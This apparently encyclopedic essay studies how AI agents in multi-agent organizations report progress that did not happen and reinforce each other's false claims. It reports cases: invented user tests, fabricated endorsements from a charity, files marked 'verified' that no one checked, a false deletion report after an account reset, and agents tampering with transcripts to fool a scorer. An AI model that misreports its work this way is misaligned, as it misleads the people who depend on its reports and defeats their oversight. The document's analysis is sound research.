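# Confabulated Progress and Mutual Reinforcement in Organizations Staffed by AI Agents

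## How organizations of AI agents work and what a false progress report is

An AI-staffed organization is a group of AI agents that hold different roles, exchange messages and work towards a common goal, with few or no humans among them. People have set up software teams, shops and small companies this way. Better-known examples include HurumoAI, a start-up with agents for employees, and the AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which agents share a group chat and a goal. The agents write code, send emails and fill in spreadsheets. They also report on their work, summarize it and hand it over to one another. Sometimes an agent reports work that nobody did, and such a report is called confabulated progress. In an organization, the false claim usually spreads beyond its first reader because colleagues base their plans on it.

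### What an agent can know

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which this software turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back, connects the model to outside tools and keeps some form of memory. The agent works in a loop. It writes a plan, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result and plans again.

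A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while it writes, including what it has written so far. *Context windows*, a help page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the window to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model learned from. The window has a fixed size, and a new session starts with a fresh one. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that, as a result, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

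An agent can therefore learn about its past work only from the text in its context, the output of the tools it calls, and notes that it or a colleague stored earlier. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, another help page, describes a standing instruction that tells the model to check its memory files for such notes before doing anything else, to record progress as it goes, and to assume that its context could vanish at any moment. The page also advises marking a feature complete only after an end-to-end test has confirmed that it works, so that the progress log is reliable for the next session.

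A person who finds "ran the user tests on Friday" in an old notebook can check the note against their own memory of that day. An agent has no separate memory to check its notes against, so it can't tell a true note from a false one unless it uses a tool to inspect the system state, meaning the actual condition of the files, accounts and databases. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) treats it as a standard type of failure when an agent implicitly assumes its memory is accurate and never validates the content.

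### Who talks to whom

Researchers commonly sort groups of agents by their lines of communication. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) repeats a widely used list of four structures: centralized, layered, decentralized and shared message pool. In an office, these would be, respectively, a manager with workers, a pipeline, peers in a group chat, and colleagues who coordinate through shared files.

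A manager agent splits up a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. Reid and colleagues note that the workers generally cannot see the whole task, so a manager's mistake in dividing it affects all of them. The manager can also miss much of the work if it reads a worker's closing message but not the fifty commands the worker ran. Some frameworks deliberately limit what agents see. Google's *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* describes one in which each agent sees the minimum context by default and must use tools to fetch more.

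In a pipeline, each agent's output is the next agent's input. *ST-EVO* (2026) gives two examples, MetaGPT and ChatDev, in which agents with job titles write software in sequence. In a group chat of peers, no agent is in charge and every agent reads all the messages.

Agents can coordinate through files alone, without conversation. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on a shared codebase in early 2026 with no manager and no chat. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a common folder, did the work, merged it with everyone else's and deleted the file. Each session began in an empty environment, and the agent learned the state of the project from progress files left by earlier sessions. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. So agents can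 produce working software from one another's notes, at least when, as here, they also have an extensive set of automatic tests to check the work.

Many systems mix these forms. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which workers read from and add to a shared "blackboard". In one version, a manager agent comments on their output, and in the other, it orders them to redo it.

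### Reporting, delegating and summarizing

Truth can get lost in any of these arrangements, and it tends to happen in the same three acts.

The first is reporting. A status report is text that the model composes, and nothing in the process forces it to match the system state. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) measured the gap in a simulated customer-service job. Agents had to end each message to the customer with a tag for the stage the task had reached, and the tag was compared with the simulator's records. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, tagged the stage correctly at more than 87% of checkpoints before acting and after finishing, but at under 12% in between. Most of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage the agent had already left. The newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time in mid-task, once the scorers ignored a formatting fault, but then failed to acknowledge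 completion about half the time. Agents can therefore understate their progress as well as overstate it. Overstating it is more harmful. In one telecom task, the agent declared the job done with the connection at 27.5 megabits per second, when the task required at least 200, and the software accepted the claim and stopped.

Reports from real work also often contain false claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports that coding agents had written for human developers with logs of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Most of these agents were answering to a person, who could object, but an agent that picks up the task later may have no account of what happened except the report.

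When an agent delegates work, its helpers report to it, and it then reports to the user. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents folders to review and checked which files they had opened. In a controlled comparison, telling agents to use subagents (helpers that the main agent starts and directs) led to more complete reviews. Among the reviews that still had gaps, agents claimed that half were complete and, depending on the model, failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100%. Caveats can also be lost when the main agent passes on a helper's findings. In one case that Yang and colleagues traced, a helper suggested that a piece of audio software might not be receiving sound. The main agent told the user as fact that the software carried no audio.

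Summarizing has the same effect over time. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports that after 40 actions an agent in the AI Village decides what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent condenses it and continues from the shorter version. This process preserves conclusions better than doubts. Rewriting also doesn't reliably remove mistakes. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for existing errors in a memory that persist as the agent repeatedly rewrites it. *HaluMem* (2025), a test of memory systems, found that much of the trouble arises when memories are stored and updated, and that these errors pass into later answers.

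### How an invented update becomes a fact

In a made-up example, a small company with a manager agent, a product agent and a developer agent sells an app for booking appointments. Nobody has tested the app with users yet.

1. On Monday the manager agent asks the product agent how user testing is going. The product agent's context contains the question and a project plan with "user testing" on it, but no trace of a test. The accurate answer would be that testing has not started. The agent writes: "Going well. We ran eight sessions on Friday, and six people got stuck on the payment page."
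2. At the end of the session the product agent saves a note: "User testing: 8 sessions, 6 stuck on payment." It looks exactly like a note about a real test.
3. The manager agent condenses the day's messages for the team log: "User testing done. Payment page needs redesign." The figures have gone, and a recommendation has appeared.
4. On Tuesday both agents start new sessions and load their notes. The developer agent asks whether the redesign is really necessary. The manager agent cites the log, and the product agent confirms it from its own note. The developer agent now has two sources that agree, and both go back to one sentence from Monday.
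5. The developer agent redesigns the page and labels the change "fix payment page after user testing". The redesign is real, and to anyone who reads the project history later it looks like further proof that the testing happened.

An agent needs no motive to make the first false progress report. *The Polite Liar* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a user asks a chatbot for the time in Tokyo. The chatbot answers 3:47 p.m., then admits that it can't access the time when the user doubts the answer. It gave a time because the question called for one. An agent asked for a progress update can produce one in much the same way, even if it has no progress to report.

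By Tuesday the product agent is accurately repeating its note and no longer inventing anything, so a check on whether agents quote their records correctly would find nothing wrong. An external check, which compares the report with the system state, would expose the claim. Here that means opening the calendar or the folder where the recordings should be. The check is easy on Monday, but each day after that, more notes and code depend on the answer. Kozobarich observed that Village agents often catch such slips within a session, when they can still go back to their action logs, but that after enough summaries the next agent inherits the conclusion.

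### Confabulation, error, overstatement and lying

"Confabulation" comes from the study of human memory, where it means filling a gap with a false story that the teller confidently believes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies the term to false answers from language models that no change in prompt or procedure can correct, probably because the model lacks the information or cannot access it. The paper distinguishes these from errors that a model makes despite having the information. Many false work reports don't meet this definition, because the log that contradicts them is in the agent's own context. "Confabulated progress" is a looser term for any report of work or results that do not exist, whatever the cause.

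The same question about user testing could have drawn four kinds of false answer:

| Kind | In the made-up company | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | No test took place, and the agent describes eight sessions | No trace of the work in the logs, and no sign that the agent had registered its absence |
| Honest error | Five sessions took place, and the agent miscounts them as eight | A real record that the agent misread, or a false note that it trusted |
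| Overstatement | Two sessions took place, and the agent reports that testing is complete | Real work in the logs that falls short of the claim |
| Lying | No test took place, the agent has registered this, and it reports eight sessions in order to mislead | Reasoning that states the truth before the report denies it, answers that change when the agent expects a check, or attempts to hide the record |

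Overstatement seems to be the most common kind of false progress report in practice. Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted, and 69% of them exaggerated what real work had achieved. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Some other claims could plausibly be honest errors, such as that of an agent that added four items to a to-do list of six and reported a total of fourteen.

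Logs can establish whether a report is false, but they provide much less evidence of why. Smyth and colleagues therefore define overclaiming without reference to intent, as a final response that asserts something contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context. Their prompts did not pressure the agents to conceal anything, yet 53% of the incomplete reviews claimed to be complete. An instruction to deceive therefore cannot explain these claims, but the result does not show what the model represented internally when it wrote them. A later confession adds little evidence, because a model can produce an apology simply because it fits the conversation. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident that offers stronger evidence of intent, in which agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. The evaluation group METR found clear signs of faked tool calls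 in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. An invented round of user testing can be explained without assuming such intent.

### Two ways for a false claim to spread

In an error cascade, a false claim passes down a chain of agents, and each agent takes it as a premise. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The other agents use the forecast without evaluating it. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent clears the factory schedule, and the logistics agent books the trucks.

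In mutual reinforcement, one agent makes a claim, a second agrees, and the first treats the agreement as support. Reid and colleagues call the underlying tendency conformity bias and stress that a group can become sure of something no member was confident about at the start. Kozobarich writes that in the Village, "the convergence itself begins to feel like evidence." This can end in false consensus, in which most of the group lastingly accepts the same false claim. Researchers have built a formal model of how groups reach it.

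In the made-up company, the redesign is a cascade, and Tuesday's exchange of confirmations is the beginning of reinforcement. Someone can repair a pure cascade by correcting the forecast and rerunning the later steps, but after reinforcement, correcting the first agent may not be enough, because the others now cite each other. Agents can also agree without influencing each other. Those that run on the same underlying model may make the same mistake independently, and from outside the result looks just like a consensus.

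False progress reports are explained in three ways. The first is that the organization itself produces them, through its roles, its meetings and its constant demand for updates. The second is that the models are at fault and better ones will report truthfully; Anthropic, for instance, found its Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. The third is that poor task design and missing checks are to blame. The three views differ on whether errors grow as agents pass them on, whether AI managers and reviewers catch them, and who is responsible for them.

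## Recorded cases of invented progress and shared false beliefs

Some of the fullest accounts of false progress reports come from a journalist's start-up, a public experiment, a university lab and a research project whose own records contained errors. Outsiders can check some accounts much better than others.

### HurumoAI

Evan Ratliff, a journalist, set up HurumoAI in the summer of 2025 to see whether a start-up could run on agents. He explains in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that two agents were his co-founders and three were employees. He was the only human, apart from an intern who came later. In Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, he says that Kyle Law was chief executive and Megan Flores ran sales and marketing. A third agent was both chief technology officer and chief product officer, and a fourth was head of human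 resources and "Chief Happiness Officer". The fifth, Tyler, was mostly idle because the company had nothing to sell.

Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher, helped Ratliff connect several services so that the agents could make phone calls, send emails and chat on Slack. At first, the agents couldn't carry information from one service to another. When Ratliff asked the Flores agent about the company's name, which they had already settled, it replied that it was having doubts about "DataSync". He and Bohacek then gave each agent a Google document as its memory. The document logged everything the agent had done and said, and the agent drew on it in later conversations.

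In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff recalls an agent phoning him to report, falsely, that the team had done user testing and had 200 users. He told Scientific American that agents called him like this "all the time" and "out of the blue". By his own account, though, the agents did nothing until an email, a Slack message or a calendar alert triggered them, so something must have prompted the calls. A reminder to update a co-founder, for instance, would require an agent to give an update even if it had no news.

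The memory documents preserved and amplified details about the agents, whether or not the agents had invented them. Ratliff had given the Kyle Law agent only a few lines of background: it worked in start-ups, was thinking of founding one, and got up at 6 a.m. to check the markets. When he asked it on the phone to say more about itself, it added a degree from Stanford and jobs at two earlier start-ups. This answer went into its memory document. The next time someone asked, the agent found the answer there and repeated it, and the repetition went into the document too. The document eventually ran to about 300 pages. The agent also came to mention its early rising constantly, a detail Ratliff had written himself.

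The documents also failed to keep the agents informed. On Clearer Thinking, Ratliff explained that he couldn't tell which parts of the 300 pages an agent drew on, and that Bohacek had trouble forcing it to use particular parts. When an agent missed the passage it needed, it often made up an answer, so a longer record did not necessarily mean fewer inventions.

Ratliff also had trouble getting the agents to stop talking. If someone asked about their weekend, one agent would describe a hike near San Francisco, another would reply that it loved that trail, and each message would trigger the next. These chats could last for hours, and as far as Ratliff could tell, they ended only when his account with Lindy AI, the platform that ran the agents, had no credits left. He later told agents to contribute only once or twice to a conversation, and Bohacek wrote a script that gave each agent a fixed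 number of turns in a meeting.

In another episode, Ratliff logged into the Flores agent's email from his phone, which set off an accurate security alert. The Flores agent contacted the Law agent, and on a phone call they convinced each other that there had been a security breach. Soon they were telling everyone to change their passwords. Ratliff points out that a human would simply have asked whether a colleague was trying to log in.

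The company did produce an app, Sloth Surf, for people who are about to procrastinate. A user enters what they were going to watch, and an agent watches it for them and emails a summary. Ratliff wrote none of the code, and he says thousands of people have used the app. The Law agent could also find hundreds of investors interested in AI and send them tailored pitches within about 15 minutes. Some addresses were wrong, and the company had raised no money when Ratliff spoke to Scientific American. He contrasts programming, where one can run the code to see if it works, with the agents' other duties, where he saw no fundamental improvement.

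The agents both made and accepted false reports. The Flores agent supervised Julia, a human intern hired to run social media. Ratliff says that a person could tell this agent the work was done, and it would reply enthusiastically, look for the work, and fail to find it, with no consequences. The agent also sometimes invented a meeting to get out of an awkward call with him.

Ratliff estimated that "like, 10 percent" of what the agents told him was completely made up, but he said this in a joking exchange and did not describe any count behind it. The agents' overall effect on his time is also hard to estimate. Giving them research tasks saved him time, but tasks that required continuing judgement, such as deciding which product suggestions to take up, took longer than doing them himself.

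His podcast about the company, *Shell Game*, includes recordings of the agents, so there is little reason to doubt that they talked this way. The recordings may not be typical, though, since he set out to make a funny show. He also warns that people who don't know an agent's prompt "don't really know what's happening", and gives Anthropic's experiment with an agent running a vending machine as an example. The same caution applies to HurumoAI, because Ratliff had told the agents to act as start-up employees, and an employee who is asked about the weekend is expected to describe one. The hike is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than the user testing, which a real employee would not have made up. Ratliff also switched between models often, so it's hard to attribute the behavior to any one of them.

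### The contact list in the AI Village

The AI Village shows in more detail how a false claim spreads through a group, because visitors can follow the agents' group chat. AI Digest has run it every weekday since 1 April 2025, according to the AI Village blog. In May and June of that year, four agents worked two hours a day on a goal they had partly chosen, which was to write a story, called *Resonance*, and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

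The AI agents organizing the event made things up from the start. AI Village's own post, *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, recounts that o3, an OpenAI model, invented a budget, began looking for venues with it, and insisted that it could phone them. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, joined partway through and announced on its first day that the draft story was about 4,500 words long, though it had never opened the draft, according to AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*.

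Then o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. Sonnet took the request as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". Because the file had the right name, it seemed that only its contents were missing, and all four agents spent the next four days trying to recover them.

The agents kept looking for the list even though several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so to a colleague these would have looked like technical proof that the files existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the Village helpdesk. Sonnet's version also included three venues. Eventually the agents accepted that there was no list.

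Meanwhile, the agents overlooked real sign-ups. According to the timeline, two days before the event they thought nobody had confirmed, until Opus opened the sign-up form and found eight responses. An organizer had already had to write to them that no responses had been lost, and that the idea of lost responses was in their notes because one agent had made it up and "you all recorded it to your memory".

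The organizers estimate in AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the search took more than eight hours, which fits four days at two hours a day. The timeline gives 48 hours for the whole project, so the agents spent about a sixth of it on a list that did not exist. The event still took place in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came.

AI Digest blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the false belief to every agent. The organizer's message points to the agents' notes as a second cause, since each agent had written the claim into its own. The agents would have reloaded those notes several times over four days, and an agent that reads a claim in its own notes doesn't need a colleague to persuade it. Training agents to disagree more would help with sycophancy but would not remove the false notes.

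Whether the group remembered a claim had little to do with whether it was true. Gemini 2.5 Pro made artwork for the story and emailed an image to all the other agents. They ignored it, and Gemini eventually forgot about it too. The organizers contrast this with the list, which persisted, and write that they are still exploring why the outcomes differed.

*What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a later post by the organizers (Tekofsky), describes a case in the same project where one agent did catch another's false report. Users had urged the agents to vote on whether o3 should stay in charge, and o3 announced a result in its own favor without checking. Sonnet checked the count and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3, which then gave up the role. Sonnet could disprove the claim by opening the tally, but there was no such record to open for the mailing list, and an agent that fails to find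 a file can always suppose that it is in another folder.

That also helps explain why the human corrections had so little effect. Kozobarich describes a Village incident, either this one or one much like it, in which agents searched for a nonexistent document and interpreted the humans' denial as gaslighting. The agents treated their logs of the search and of their discussions about the document as evidence that it was real. In a history of the Village, an agent later described the episode as the moment when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

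The organizers have access to the agents' chats, notes and computers, so this case is better documented than HurumoAI. However, they write informally and partly to amuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summary, which carries a warning that it may be inaccurate. The summary dates the trouble with the list to a week before the agents settled on a park, while the organizers' post dates it to afterwards.

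### Three hundred emails

Later in 2025 the Village agents had a different goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and it and three other Claude agents began to promote it to charities. A second campaign advertised a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcasters. Tekofsky reports that in two weeks the four agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained factual errors, inventions or possibly lies. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

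The best-documented invented claim began when the charity Heifer International replied to two of the agents and turned both down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a reply showed the charity had reviewed the tool. It told its colleagues that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that they could use this as "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the agents went on to claim that Heifer had tested the tool, then that a senior director had tested it personally, and then that the charity was deploying it globally. By the end, Kozobarich reports, they were writing that Heifer's teams used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

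The error seems to have started with Sonnet 4.5's misreading, but a cascade from that misreading does not seem to fully explain it, because Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection and understood it correctly. Opus's memory contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof, yet it wrote emails saying that Heifer had endorsed the tool. Tekofsky calls this "doublethink", which describes the behavior but does not explain it.

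The game campaign provides a rough comparison, because this time no colleague had supplied a false claim. Most of the agents wrote accurate emails at first but started making things up after five to ten of them. Sonnet 4.5 made things up from the start. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game as a warm-up. Sonnet 3.7 produced testimonials and usage figures, and its written reasoning at that point mentioned only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". An agent trying to persuade strangers can therefore invent endorsements without help from the group. The group may have made the Heifer claim more uniform and extravagant, but it can't be the whole cause.

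Other models did this to different degrees. GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar made-up claims, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven that were truthful. So few emails are only weak evidence of a difference between models, and Tekofsky suspects that GPT-5 would have gone further if it had sent more. The organizers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

The post also lists false reports of finished work. Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up Instagram and Google landing pages for its online shop, but a fan wrote in to point out that none of this had happened. Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong without having matched a single pair of tiles. Gemini often made the opposite kind of error. It blamed faulty software for its own trouble pressing buttons and gave up on tasks it could have continued.

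By then the organizers had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each. They had not noticed any agent state in its reasoning that it meant to lie and then do so. This is some evidence against widespread, deliberate deception, but it depends on agents writing down their intentions and on the organizers spotting them. Tekofsky is also cautious, calling the statements "self-serving falsehoods" and saying that the models apparently should have known better.

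For o3 she proposes a mechanism that requires no intent to deceive. In her account, when o3 lacked a piece of information, such as a user name for an account, it often made up a plausible placeholder. It might label the data "synthetic" at the time, but the label could be lost when it later condensed its memory, leaving a user name that looked real. The organizers compared the models and found that this happened much more often with o3 than with the others.

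### False completion reports in *Agents of Chaos*

Unlike the agents in the Village, those in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) mostly did not share a goal. Over two weeks in February 2026, 20 researchers interacted with six agents, each with a human owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the study concerns attacks, but the researchers also noticed that agents reported tasks as complete when the system state showed that they were not.

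In the clearest example, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After looking for alternatives, it suggested resetting the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and the researcher approved. Ash ran the reset and reported that it was complete and the secret was gone, but it had wiped only the email setup on its own machine. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website and had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

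When the owner asked Ash to write a post about the previous day, Ash repeated the story on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with the message that nuclear options work. A day later the researchers learned that an agent outside the lab had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". It is unclear whether that agent had read the post, but the deletion it cited never took place.

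Ash's other reports could be misleading without being plainly false. Asked to time-stamp a file and watch it for changes, it started two background programs and declared "Setup Complete!" Both programs were running as reported, but neither had a stopping condition. In another case, Ash removed some researchers' names from its memory files and said "the record is gone", but the names were still in the context of its current session. Shapira and colleagues note that Ash's later explanation of the difference between the files and the context was accurate but sounded like an evasion.

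In the same study, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They began with a question about how agents coordinate and went on to design a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. According to one version of the paper, the conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. But according to the version on the project's website, which links to the raw logs, the agents talked for about an hour on 8 February and then stopped by themselves. The shorter figure seems more reliable because it comes with a date and a record of how the exchange ended.

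The exchange ended after one hour despite an instruction to keep replying, which suggests that agents can sometimes tell when a conversation has run its course. A nine-day loop would have suggested that they can't. The exchange also compares favorably with the hiking chats at HurumoAI, which continued until the credits ran out.

The experiment tried to reproduce an earlier incident in which two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. The researchers had been wrong about the cause of that loop. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Anyone who saw only the chat could easily have blamed the agents for continuing the conversation.

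The study has strengths as evidence because its researchers are named, its logs are published and, in the case of the deleted email, an owner checked the mailbox himself. It is less informative about AI-staffed organizations because people started most of the agents' actions, the agents had different owners, and the researchers were trying to make the agents fail.

### The Failure-First metrics file

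A project's records can go badly wrong even when no one invents results. Failure-First, a project that evaluates the safety of AI systems, did its work through a series of agent sessions coordinated by shared files. One file held the official statistics, including the number of test results that a language model had graded, and a "Last verified" date. A human operator eventually queried the database and found that the file was wrong.

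| | Metrics file | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Graded results | 17,311 | 10,944 |
| Ungraded results | 220 | 6,342 |
| Total of the two | 17,531 | 17,286 |
| Models | 146 | 144 |

The statistics file overstated the graded results by 58% and hid a backlog of more than 6,000. According to the project's account, an early session recorded a figure, and later sessions copied it forward, adding phrases such as "verified against DB" and updating the date without querying the database. At least once, an agent checked the file against a second shared file and found that they agreed, but the second file had taken its numbers from the first.

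Failure-First calls this "verification hallucination". The false progress report here is the word "verified", since no agent had made the check it describes. The project could not identify the session that introduced the number. However, the database held 17,286 results in total, only 25 fewer than the 17,311 that the file listed as graded, so an agent may have entered the count of all results, or something close to it, in the wrong row. If this guess is right, an honest error became an official figure because later agents vouched for it.

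The case also shows that agents can reinforce a claim without talking to each other. Each session only had to read the file and renew the date. A reader would take a series of recent verification dates as a sign of repeated checks, so the figure seemed more reliable with each renewal.

This is Failure-First's account of its own work. The project presents the episode as support for its wider theory of AI safety and links the research to its commercial services, which gives it a reason to find the lesson important. It does not say how many sessions repeated the figure or whether the error affected any published result. However, the account is embarrassing to the project, which also admits that a single case can't establish how common the problem is or how large such errors usually are.

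### Common features and missing numbers

In these cases, it was usually easy to check a report against the state of the system. Ash's owner opened a mailbox, and Failure-First's operator queried a database. People made most of these checks, but Sonnet's recount of the votes shows that an agent can make them too. It was harder to get agents to act on a correction. The Village agents were told the truth about the mailing list several times and kept searching, and Opus 4.1 wrote about Heifer's support even though it had Heifer's rejection in its notes.

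The cases differ more in how much they depended on a group. The mailing list case required one agent to mention the list and another to create the file. But a single agent wrote Kyle Law's biography, and Ash reported the deletion without encouragement from colleagues. Influence between agents can't explain those two cases, and the four-day search is hard to explain by looking only at the individual model.

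None of the accounts provides a rate of false reports, which would require counting and checking every report the agents made, including the accurate ones. Ratliff's 10% is an impression. The Village's 300 emails come closest, but the share containing errors is given only as "most," and those errors range from small factual slips to invented endorsements. Shapira and colleagues write that they did not set out to estimate failure rates, because a single example is enough to show that a weakness exists. Selection could distort the picture in either direction, since accurate reports attract little coverage and false reports that nobody checks go unnoticed.

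These cases have no human comparison group. People also exaggerate in sales emails and sign off on figures they haven't checked, and Failure-First likens its agents to the auditors who relied on what Enron's managers told them. Ratliff remarks that a company would normally ease out a human employee who made things up, whereas all of his agents did it. That may be a real difference, but measuring it would require giving a human team and a team of agents the same work, with the same pressure to report progress, and checking both sets of reports in the same way. The test would also need recent agents, because the models named in these incidents all date from early 2026 or before.

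## The view that the organization itself produces the false account

According to one explanation of these cases, a company's records can become false without any agent lying or inventing anything. An agent accurately describes only the part of an incident that concerns its job. The next agent works from that description instead of the incident itself, and leaves out something else. After a few handoffs, the records give a false account as a whole, though each agent acted reasonably on the information it had. If this is right, testing agents one at a time won't reveal the problem, and using more truthful models won't solve it.

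Jeremy McEntire, an engineering manager and independent researcher, developed a theory of this kind for human organizations before he applied it to agents. In *Dysmemic Pressure*, McEntire (2024) argues that people in different jobs want different things, and that what they tell each other can stop matching reality as a result. In Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*, he gives the example of a project manager judged on speed and an engineer judged on reliability, who will describe the same situation differently although neither is lying. Agents with different role prompts might do the same.

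He also relies on the data processing inequality. Let X be what happened, Y the first agent's summary of it, and Z a report that a second agent writes from Y alone. According to the theorem, I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The second agent can't recover a fact that the first one left out, however capable the second agent is.

The theorem is sound, but it applies only if the second agent has no other source of information about what happened. It doesn't apply to an agent that opens the log or queries the database. A summary can also leave out information and still be entirely true, so the theory needs a further step that turns an omission into a false statement.

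*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues more broadly that any group with a goal has to solve the same problems of organizing, whether its members are people or software, and that the failures in a catalogue of 1,642 recorded agent runs fit those problems almost perfectly. This fit is weak evidence about what caused the failures, because categories broad enough to cover every organization will also cover most things that go wrong in a group. Blaming the organization requires knowing whether the same agents would have done better alone.

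### Helios Field Services

Rohit Krishnan made that comparison in a simulated company in 2026 and described it in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*. Alethios' *Rohit Krishnan* introduces him as chief product officer of Bodo.AI. The simulated company, Helios Field Services, had service tickets, email, Slack, billing records and a running clock. Its five agents were Maya Ortiz (operations), Arun Mehta (finance), Elena Park (customers), Priya Nair (engineering) and Daniel Hart (risk and compliance). Each could see and change different parts of the company's systems.

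The simulation begins with an outage at an important customer, Clearwater Medical. Part of the cause is a decision to hold an approval. Helios also has a service-level agreement, a promise to the customer about service, and a clock that times the outage against it. Once the outage passes a set limit, Helios should open a credit for the customer and a review. The evidence arrives bit by bit, and the agents write up the incident as they go:

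1. The finance agent's entry mentions "release timing" but not the decision to hold the approval.
2. The engineering agent reads that entry and writes about the sequence of the release. The hold has now disappeared completely.
3. The operations agent reads the engineering entry, changes the work order to "monitoring" and adds a note about a handoff.
4. Around round 5, decisive evidence reaches all five agents. None of them corrects the company's records, and they write five more accounts that continue the earlier story.
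5. By round 6, the agents have settled on a version without the cause. In the billing system, the service clock ends up stopped, although the outage had lasted past the limit.

Krishnan gives the order of the first three steps but not their round numbers. The steps follow the theory closely, since "release timing" was a fair description from the finance desk, and each later agent simplified what it had read. The stopped clock then turned an incomplete account into a false entry that an auditor would see and that could cost the customer its credit.

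Compression explains the rest less well. From round 5 every agent could see the missing fact but did not act on it, much as Opus 4.1 disregarded Heifer's rejection in the AI Village. Krishnan also reports that the agents' written reasons contradicted their changes to the official record, which he would call misconduct in a human manager.

Krishnan guesses that agents prefer the account they have already given and treat their job descriptions as limits. If so, no agent corrected the record because none had that job. He tried the scenario with and without pressure from leadership, and the pressure didn't seem to matter. This is some evidence against a theory in which competing interests distort messages, because more pressure should have distorted them more.

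He gave the same scenario, with the same random seeds, to a single agent, and it did not drift. He concludes that the agents were individually aligned and that the trouble came from combining them. But the single agent also had no colleague's summary to rely on and no division of duties that could leave the correction to someone else. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from any effect of the group as such.

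Krishnan reports that the result was hard to produce. The agents were cautious when a scenario looked like a test of whether they would lie about a cause. When a scenario tempted them to play down an incident, the serious evidence was so visible that they kept the higher severity rating. In another version, they had official process controls and kept the service clock right. Some early prompts prevented drift by telling the agents to read carefully and revise stale explanations. A lasting memo that every role could see also prevented it, because the company then behaved "like a group editing one note."

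Helios therefore shows that this kind of drift can happen, but not how often. Krishnan was looking for a setting that would produce it, and he doesn't name the models or say how many runs he did. In Strange Loop Canon's *Can we build a management flight simulator?*, he compares Vei, the simulator behind Helios, to GPT-2, an early and limited language model. The scenarios that failed to produce drift suggest that it depends on agents seeing different things and having no instruction to revise what they wrote. But a shared document doesn't always prevent false accounts. At Failure-First, the false figure lasted because it was in a shared file that every session relied on.

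### The discount that nobody approved

A larger experiment found a similar pattern in ten models from seven vendors. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company in which agents pass along information about a customer's discount. In one run, a meeting transcript recorded that a finance manager was personally inclined to support 18% off, but that the pricing committee had not approved it. A later summary omitted the lack of committee approval. The customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount was approved.

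In 38 of 150 runs (25%), the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Every model did this at least once, from one run in 15 with Grok 4.3 to nine in 15 with DeepSeek V3.2.

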